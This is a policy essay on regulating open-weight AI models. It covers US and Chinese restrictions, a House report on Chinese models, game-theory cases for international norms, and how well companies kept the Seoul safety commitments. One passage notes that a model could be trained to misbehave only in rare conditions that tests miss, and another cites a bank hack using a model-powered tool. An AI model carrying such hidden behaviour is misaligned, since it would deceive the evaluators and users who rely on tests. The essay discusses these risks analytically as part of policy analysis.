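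In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) warned in July that officials would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models well above the level of GLM-5.2 within six months. Lambert expected reviews of open models to go more slowly than those of closed models, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively. With about a month of that period left, the prediction looks too pessimistic. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's and Amazon's models all came out without an American ban. Officials have restricted a closed model but not yet an open one.

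At a meeting about the review programme, a representative of Reflection, which was then preparing its first open model, argued for exemptions based on capability. This would have helped Reflection, but it is a reasonable idea, because reviewing a model can do little good if anyone can already download a stronger one. An article in Tech Policy Press rightly objects to a broader exemption for all open-weight models. It calls banning open models "a terrible idea", but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

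### Stopping hosting and downloads

A government could order download sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model, and forbid cloud companies to run it. This would affect most legitimate users, because most lack the hardware to run a leading model and rent access from a host. It would affect a criminal group with its own computers much less, because the group could use a foreign site or get the file from someone who downloaded it before the ban. Lambert makes the same objection to a ban that China doesn't adopt, since anyone who wants to do harm could still get the model.

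The TikTok case suggests how a law restricting Chinese models might fare in court. After an attempt to ban TikTok failed in 2020, Congress passed a law in 2024 that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because TikTok collected data on about 170 million Americans. Congress could pass a similar law on Chinese models, but the argument about data would be weaker, because an American company can run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines without sending DeepSeek any data.

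Hosts may be more useful for limiting misuse than for removing models. Like closed developers, they can ban customers who attack other people's systems. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act, and that governments should abandon export controls that fail. Bans by hosts wouldn't affect people who run their own copies, but they would cover the many customers who can't afford to, without taking the model away from people who don't misuse it.

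### Limits on government and critical industries

A government can most easily restrict its own purchases. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order relies on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek, but private businesses and individuals may still use the models.

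An agency can obey such an order only if it knows what it has bought. A supplier can download a model, train it further, give it a new name and build it into a customer service program. The agency may then not know that the program contains DeepSeek, and the supplier may not know either if it bought the model from someone else.

Rules meant to keep out a few suppliers can also affect many others. In August the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, was revising a contract clause on AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Such an exclusion could hurt all three companies' business, but federal researchers could also lose tools they can inspect and run privately.

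### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees obtained documents and briefings from the short-term rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

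The report's claim that Chinese models are already widespread is believable, and OpenRouter's figures and AT&T's plans support it. But three companies chosen for an investigation can't show how common their use is, and the report finds that much of it is hard to track. The investigation contributes more by explaining that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairs accept that the United States has lacked an open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers want.

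The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that models will be harder to deal with because people can copy and rename them, and the results are hard to trace.

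The comparison is useful for tracing but a poor guide to the effort involved, because a model is usually easier to replace than a telephone network. The report's foreword says that replacing models can take months of work, whereas removing equipment already built into networks takes years.

The chairs also point to a series of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more specific evidence of harm than most warnings about open models offer, but it is weaker evidence for restricting weights, because DeepSeek also sells access through an API and the attacker could have used the model without downloading it. An American ban on downloads would have mattered even less to an attacker working from another country.

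The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard on where models come from, systematic tests of Chinese models, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. The report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The bill of materials may be the most useful of these, since any limit on purchases depends on knowing what a product contains. It would also help with faulty American models.

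A ban on Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure is easier to defend than a general ban. Someone could train a model to behave badly only in rare circumstances, and ordinary tests might not reveal it. A power company can reasonably avoid that risk even if nobody has shown that a particular Chinese model has such a flaw. The case is weaker for a ban across all federal contract work, which could include a contractor using a Chinese model to tidy up a spreadsheet on an isolated computer.

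Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, praised the report for explaining the danger of not competing in cheap open models. Critics had made their main objection to this kind of restriction before the report appeared. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of every model, wherever it comes from. Testing would be a better response to hacking and biological risks, because an equally capable American model would be just as useful to a criminal. But it wouldn't fully answer the worry about hidden behaviour, because that risk depends on who trained the model and which government can pressure them.

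### China's undecided policy

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for countries to "encourage open source and openness", and then called for security and control (Webster, 2026). Some people took the first call as a promise that Chinese developers would keep publishing their models. But China's rules on generative AI also require the state to give equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing is committed to both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

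Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing open models. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't consider the risks unacceptable. They also had reasons to welcome open models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and challenge the high prices of American developers.

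Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act when open models help dissidents organise, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China would have to use closely monitored platforms. Running the best models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could more plausibly change the government's mind. That threat has grown since the article appeared in mid-August, because GLM-5.3 came out less than two weeks later.

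China's draft export controls of October, which cover model weights but exempt access through an API, fit Webster's account. Licences would let officials approve some releases and refuse others without giving up openness as a policy. But China would face the same difficulty as the United States if it let companies publish weights only at home, since anyone with a copy could send it abroad. The government would have to stop open publication within China too if it wanted to keep a model's weights in the country.

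### Whether a restriction would hand the field to China

Opponents of American restrictions often say the restrictions would only help China. According to an August 2026 article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress, and governments, universities and start-ups that can't train their own models would build on Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that the United States would lose the chance to spread better safeguards through its own releases.

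The argument against banning all American open weights is strong. Suppose testers score models' hacking ability from 0 to 100, and the best Chinese open model scores 70. Stopping an American company from publishing a model that scores 60 would barely help defenders, because attackers could already download the more capable Chinese one. Customers who wanted open weights would also have one fewer alternative to Chinese models.

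The argument is much weaker if the American model scores 85 and Chinese developers need four months to catch up. A restriction would then keep that level of ability from attackers for four months, which defenders could use to fix their software, although the United States would lose some influence over foreign users in the meantime. A rule that applied only to models clearly more dangerous than any already public would avoid most of the drawbacks of a general ban. Regulators would have to update the threshold often, because each new Chinese release could make it unnecessary to restrict models of similar ability.

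Limits on Chinese models inside the United States wouldn't take American models away from anyone abroad, and they might give American open developers more customers at home. But American businesses would face higher prices and less choice. Uren opposes an outright ban for this reason, noting that Chinese models are cheap, that companies can run them on their own hardware, and that one helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in when American models refused.

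The claim also assumes that China will keep publishing open weights no matter what the United States does. A July article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that America can't risk regulating AI because China won't. The October draft supports that view, though Beijing could still approve nearly every release. If China did restrict its best weights, an American ban would leave much of the open-weight field to France's Mistral and any other developers that still published.

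Subsidies could reduce the dependence on China without a ban. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Under the plan, federal agencies would also prefer secure American open models where they need to adapt a model or run it themselves. Congress has been considering a more modest bill, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes as promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. The safety standards would be the difficult part of Hedlin's plan, because nobody yet has safeguards that reliably survive release, and without them the government could fund more of the models it considers dangerous.

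## The argument for global norms

A government that stops its own developers from publishing a dangerous model gains little if a developer abroad publishes a similar one. Countries could avoid this by restricting the publication of such models together. That would require an international norm, a shared expectation about how states or developers should act, whether or not it is legally binding.

People often use "norm" loosely for other kinds of rule.

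| | What it is | What happens to someone who breaks it | How it might apply to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | A shared expectation about how to act | Criticism, distrust or retaliation | Developers everywhere expect one another to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it |
| Technical standard | A common way to build or measure something | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires it | A method for measuring how well safeguards resist removal |
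| Voluntary commitment | A promise by particular companies or governments | Embarrassment, and perhaps pressure from other signatories | Six developers promise to use that method |
| Treaty | A written agreement that binds states under international law | Whatever the treaty provides and other states will enforce | Governments agree to forbid releases that fail the test |

A norm can exist without the other three. Security researchers commonly give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it, though no treaty requires this. In AI, Özcan and colleagues saw signs of a norm in OpenAI's 2025 decision to delay its open-weight model for safety reasons. But they found no common standard for when a developer should publish weights, and OpenAI was applying its own framework with no outside check.

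### What has to be true

The case for a global norm on dangerous open-weight models needs five premises:

1. Models and the harm they do cross borders.
2. National rules leave gaps that one country can exploit.
3. A shared norm would change what developers and governments do.
4. Outsiders can check whether they comply.
5. The gains exceed the costs.

There is little doubt about the first premise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the risks spread between countries and nobody can reverse a release. Developers in rival countries also have similar accidents. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that went beyond the intended limits of their safety tests. But many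 harms stay local, such as those caused when a benefits office relies on a biased model, and national law can deal with them. The premise therefore supports a norm on a short list of dangers, but not worldwide rules for all AI.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 support the second premise. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If the American government had blocked gpt-oss, anyone looking for that knowledge could have downloaded a Chinese model.

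The United States looks unlikely to manage without international cooperation now that the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that it could, if it kept its lead through strong controls on chip exports and very strong security for model weights. But a lead would not stop criminals from using the weaker models that are already public.

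### Two countries with a dangerous model

The third premise depends on what each country gains and loses. Suppose developers in countries A and B have each finished a model that is much better at hacking than any public model, and each government must decide whether to let its developer publish the weights. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars a year.

- If neither country publishes, both stay at 0.
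- A country that publishes alone gains 50 from new customers and influence, and the other loses 20.
- If both publish, they share the customers and gain 10 each.
- Any release lets criminals do 30 of damage in each country. A second, similar release adds nothing, because the criminals already have what they need.

A country that publishes alone therefore ends up with 50 − 30 = 20, and the other with −20 − 30 = −50.

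| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −50, B 20 |
| A publishes | A 20, B −50 | A −20, B −20 |

A does better by publishing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gains $20 billion instead of nothing, and if B publishes, A loses $20 billion instead of $50 billion. B faces the same choice, so both publish, and each ends up $20 billion worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back wouldn't help much, because each country would gain by breaking it.

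Now suppose the models are more dangerous, and any release does 60 of damage in each country.

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −80, B −10 |
| A publishes | A −10, B −80 | A −50, B −50 |

Publishing alone now costs A 10, so A prefers to hold back if B does. But if A expects B to publish, A should publish too and lose 50 instead of 80. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A can expect

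- −80 × (1 − *p*) from holding back
- −10 × *p* − 50 × (1 − *p*) from publishing.

Holding back is better for A when *p* is above 75 per cent. A norm could raise *p* above that level, because it is meant to give each side a reason to expect the other to hold back.

Researchers disagree about which table is closer to reality. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma between countries racing to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They lower the payoffs for racing, because it makes catastrophes more likely and may not bring the winner lasting dominance. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint, which produces a stag hunt. Their argument about the dangers of racing is reasonable, but raising the payoff for restraint partly assumes that cooperation would work, which sceptics doubt.

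*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of two companies whose products can become more capable than safety research can handle. When the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. When the risk is high, restraint can last but unlimited racing cannot. If this is right, good evidence that a model is dangerous could by itself move two governments from the first table to the second, so countries have a reason to share test results even if they can't agree on a treaty.

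Some experimental evidence supports the idea that expectations matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more at first but built up a risk to the person who chose it. Their choices depended partly on what the other person did and on fear of falling behind. However, volunteers in a laboratory are a rough guide to governments, and the unsafe choice didn't endanger anyone else.

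### What disclosure and verification change

Disclosure and verification can make each country more confident about what the other will do. In the second table, B's developer might publish its test results and let A's experts examine the model before any release. If that raised A's confidence from 60 to 90 per cent, A would hold back.

In the first table this would achieve nothing. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still gain 20 by publishing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore distinguish verification, which provides information, from enforcement, which reduces the payoff from cheating. Suppose other countries responded to a breach by refusing to sell the offender chips or host its models, reducing its payoff by 40. Publishing alone would then bring A 20 − 40 = −20, so A would prefer to hold back if B did. But the threat would deter A only if A believed the other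 countries would carry it out, and doing so might hurt their own businesses too.

Compensation could also help. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, list five things that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from failing to, little to gain by cheating, and little to lose if someone else cheats. The list fits countries as well. In the second table, if A's allies promised to make up the 20 it would lose in customers if B cheated, A's worst result would be −60 instead of −80, and A would need to be only 50 per cent confident in B.

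Verification is harder when a country can cheat in secret. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time also gets 1.0, because its rival starts racing again. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, since

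0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be nearly perfect to deter cheating. But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three, so the monitoring would be poor protection.

Gan also finds that such agreements get harder to keep. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In the example, the time its rival has to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The countries need more and more monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the problem would affect any long agreement with a fixed inspection schedule. Even good monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each country will still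 race if it expects the other to.

Restraint is also harder because companies have built more than they have announced. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that can hide a new capability for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from cheating. Publishing weights doesn't solve this, because a developer can publish one model while keeping a stronger one secret. Countries would need companies to disclose information about the models they use internally.

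### Why open weights make the problem harder

If the developer of a closed model is careless, other developers can still protect their own customers, and a government can order the careless developer to withdraw its model. With open weights, one release anywhere makes the model available to everyone, so the least cautious developer can decide the result for all developers. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to the development of very advanced AI.

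The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every developer means well. Suppose ten developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If better shared tests cut each developer's chance of error to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 18 per cent. Even one reckless developer outside the norm could undo most of that improvement.

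A norm therefore has to include every developer that can build such a model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Far fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement among the main ones is at least conceivable, though it will get harder to reach as computing becomes cheaper. The norm would also have to cover groups that can make a published model more dangerous by training it further.

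The norm must also work before release. Everyone can see when a developer has published weights, but by then it is too late to prevent copying. To find out earlier whether a developer plans to publish something dangerous, inspectors need access to a secret model. Governments and companies may refuse access because they fear inspectors will learn more than they need to.

The costs of a norm would also fall unevenly. American companies that sell access to closed models would lose little by agreeing not to publish their strongest weights, while several Chinese companies have built their foreign business on publishing theirs. Hedlin argues that if the United States proposed limits when it had no open-weight models capable enough to be affected, China could see the proposal as a pretext for hurting its AI industry. Meta's and Amazon's releases in late 2026 give China slightly less reason for that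 suspicion, though both models trail the best Chinese ones. China might accept a norm more readily if the norm also required closed developers to prove that they can monitor their models and protect the weights from theft.

### Objections to the premises

The argument for global norms assumes that outsiders can check compliance, and a common objection is that rivals will cheat. How easily outsiders could detect cheating depends on what the norm forbids. A ban on publishing open-weight models is fairly easy to check, because a developer can't win customers for a model without letting people know it exists. A ban on building the model is much harder to check. Inspectors could count chips and audit large data centres, as the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, proposes for a pause between the United States and China. More efficient training methods would make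 these checks less reliable.

Cheating on a publication norm would probably take subtler forms. A company could design its safety tests to be easy, or a government could allow a "leak" and deny responsibility. Outside testing would help with easy tests, and rules on protecting weights would help with leaks. But a norm on publishing would not stop a government from keeping a dangerous model and using it in secret.

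Other critics worry that leading companies will write rules that protect them from competitors, in which case a norm could do more harm than good. They have good reason to suspect this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells only closed models, called in September 2026 for slower development of the most capable models. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

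The best reply is that a norm can restrict what a model can do rather than who may build it. Government institutes could run the tests, and a new developer could freely publish any model no more dangerous than those people can already download. That would remove much of the advantage for established companies, but not all of it, because governments would still depend on them for much of the expertise needed to design the tests.

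The effect on poorer countries is a more serious problem. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Well-funded attackers can steal weights or distil a closed model, while a small hospital can't. At the rates Commey assumes, sophisticated attackers get a substitute after an average of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. Nobody has measured these rates, but a norm could plausibly make some defenders wait longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

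Supporters of a norm can reply that countries with weak defences would also gain a lot from fewer attacks, and that most models would stay open. They could also promise poorer countries access to the withheld models through an API. But the objection is strong unless that access is guaranteed, since customers abroad saw in June 2026 how quickly the American government could take away a closed model.

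Common rules can also commit every country to the same mistake. International banking rules from 1988 treated the government debt of rich countries as risk-free. European rules continued to do so for euro members, and banks lost heavily when Greece restructured its debt in 2012. An AI norm might similarly rely on a test that misses the most dangerous ability. Countries can reduce this risk by giving the rules an expiry date and letting individual governments be stricter. Özcan and colleagues point to the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, whose scientific board regularly reviews whether new chemistry affects the treaty. Reviews of AI rules would have to be much faster to help, because a threshold can become obsolete in a few months.

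### Aviation, banking and nuclear inspection

Countries have agreed on rules for other dangerous activities, including common minimum standards for international aviation since 1944. An unsafe aircraft, like an unsafe AI model, can harm people in another country. Governments have a strong reason to comply with the aviation standards because their airlines need permission to fly to other countries. Countries don't have the same control over open-weight models, because they can't keep out a file that their own residents download.

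Banking rules are closer to what governments might achieve soon. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, writes standards with no legal force, and its members put them into their own laws. As with AI, a country could attract business with lax rules while others share the damage from a failure. But supervisors can measure a bank's financial cushion in money, and there is no comparable unit for a model's danger. For example, a regulator can learn almost nothing from a model's score on a hacking test about its ability to help someone make biological weapons.

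The comparison with nuclear inspection works best for timing. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect diverted nuclear material before a country can turn it into a weapon, much as a country in Gan's model has to detect cheating before its rival catches up. The comparison fails for model weights, because inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Nuclear-style inspection is therefore better suited to data centres and chips than to weights.

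Rivals can also exchange safety methods without agreeing to limit themselves. Hedlin compares sharing better safeguards for open weights with the United States' decision to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Sharing safeguards would be a much easier first step than inspection, although developers don't yet have any that reliably keep working after a model's weights are released.

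### What the norm should say

A norm could require developers to publish weights, limit publication for models above some level of danger, or encourage developers to share access while keeping the weights private.

| Proposal | Main benefit | Main weakness | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require openness | Anyone can test and adapt the model | Attackers get the most dangerous models too | See whether the weights are public, though secret models would escape notice |
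| Limit openness above a threshold | Most models stay open | Countries must agree on tests and keep them current | Test models before release |
| Share access without weights | The developer can monitor use and repair faults | Users depend on the developer and its government | Examine who applied for access and who got it |

The case for requiring openness rests on real benefits. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open-weight models with increasing transparency, letting many people test them and reducing market concentration. These benefits may well outweigh the risks for ordinary models, but a duty to publish the dangerous models in the two-country example would force both countries into the worst shared result, where each loses $20 billion or $50 billion. It would also make it harder for developers to recover the cost of training.

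A global threshold would leave most models unrestricted while keeping the most dangerous ones from attackers for longer. Like a national threshold, it would have to rise as more capable models became public, so one developer's breach would raise the limit for everyone. On the 100-point scale for hacking ability used earlier, if the limit were 70 and one developer published a model that scored 85, all the others could publish up to 85. The limit could still work, provided the developer that broke it faced a penalty.

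Sharing access without weights would help defenders most if they got it before attackers had anything similar. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender, and finds that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' AI tools, not on how good the tools are. If both get the same model at once, the defender has to keep working just to avoid falling behind, whereas early access opens a gap in the defender's favour.

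Commey adds that early access gives a real head start only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. With Commey's λ of 0.95 a year, and defenders who take three months on average (μ = 4), a two-week period works about 14 per cent of the time. A six-month period works about 74 per cent of the time. Two weeks is what Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3, so a norm that merely copied that precedent would do little for most defenders.

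In Commey's fuller model, controlled access, early access for defenders, open release with safeguards and nearly unrestricted release are each best under some assumptions, which is a good reason not to apply one release rule to every model. Countries could leave most models alone and require outside tests for any model clearly more dangerous than those already public. If a model failed, defenders would get several months with it before anyone considered publishing its weights. Countries would also have to agree on who counts as a defender, because a company choosing alone may pick mostly organisations in its own country, while an attacker can look for victims anywhere.

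## International commitments so far

No international agreement yet limits which models a developer may publish. Since 2023, governments and companies have made broader promises, mostly to test dangerous models and report on how they manage the risks. Few of these promises are legally binding.

| | Who it binds | What they must disclose | Open weights | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
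| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 20 companies that signed voluntarily | A safety framework and how the company follows it, except for some secrets | No test for when to publish | Outside researchers, with no special access | Bad publicity |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Reports to the other member states | No rule | National oversight bodies and a conference of members | Negotiation between states |
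| Hiroshima Process reporting framework (2025) | Nobody; organisations choose to report | Answers to standard questions | No test for when to publish | The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't certify them | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2026) | Nobody | Nothing | A subject for study and discussion | Nobody | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Two governments, by political agreement | Incidents, on terms they haven't published | Absent from public accounts | Not announced | Not announced |
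| Manchester Compact (proposed in 2026) | G20 governments, if they agree | Risks and incidents | No explicit position | Independent experts | Not yet proposed |

### What the agreements require

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which gave each company until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company can't keep the risks below those thresholds, it must not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

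The companies also promised to explain publicly how they carry out the commitments. They may leave out information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society, but each company decides when this exception applies.

The Seoul commitments call for strong protection of "unreleased model weights" but include no test for when to release them. Their risk thresholds should still apply, because publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it. Companies must also consider foreseeable misuse, which surely includes someone removing the safeguards from an open model. A careful company might therefore find a model acceptable behind an API but not as a download, though the text doesn't explicitly require this comparison. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed, although DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have made similar promises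 in China.

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima Process. Under the G7's reporting framework, organisations answer standard questions about how they follow the code, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies among those that pledged to take part. The shared questions make companies easier to compare, but a company with something to hide can choose not to report.

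The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty that can legally bind states, but only once they ratify it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. Those that ratify must make sure that public bodies, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from other companies' AI but can choose how. The treaty exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. It would help someone challenge a biased decision about their benefits more than it would help a government stop a dangerous release.

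The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping with biological and chemical weapons. More than two years later, in July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel found that developers still set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. The signatories have changed from summit to summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, China signed the declaration at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, but declined to sign at Seoul. It signed again in Paris in 2025, where the United States and Britain declined.

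### Whether companies kept their promises

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, and six had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight signatories had still not kept the promise by November that year, including all three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI).

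Six of those eight companies publish open weights. Open developers can write frameworks, as Meta and Nvidia did, but the promise has worked worst among companies that can't correct a mistake after release. If Z.ai had published thresholds on time, outsiders could have compared them with GLM-5.3's capabilities. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI appeared only after that release. In it, Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

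A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a lack of know-how doesn't fully explain the low scores.

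Much of the wording also makes a breach hard to prove. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and seldom made clear who would decide. Several measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so once one company releases a dangerous model, the others can relax their standards without breaking any promise. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

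These scores measure documents rather than conduct. The team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped develop the criteria, and a young industry was likely to score badly against standards from industries with decades of practice. Even so, anyone can read the documents and see the vague wording.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises made to the American government in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent. On protecting weights from theft, which is also one of the Seoul promises, the average was only 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that it had never publicly described would also have scored zero.

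The most recent grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in July 2026. The table shows the grades for two of the index's six categories.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Safety framework | Information sharing |
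|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D |
| Alibaba | No | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | D- |

Signing the Seoul commitments did not guarantee a good framework. Mistral signed and got the same grade as DeepSeek, which did not sign. Z.ai, which also signed, did no better than Alibaba, which did not.

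The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Pausing was the strongest commitment in the Seoul text, which lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. A change therefore isn't automatically a breach, but Stelling and colleagues had already found companies weakening commitments without clear justification.

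Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open developers, because businesses that use its models can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The first point is a fair objection to grading Mistral on safeguards that its customers run, but it doesn't explain why an open developer couldn't publish its thresholds and test results. Mistral has an obvious interest in making this objection, and several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter control. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey.

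Laws may be having more effect than the promises did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

### The two scientific reports

Governments will struggle to agree on a limit if they can't agree on what models can do. Two international reports are meant to give them the same facts. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

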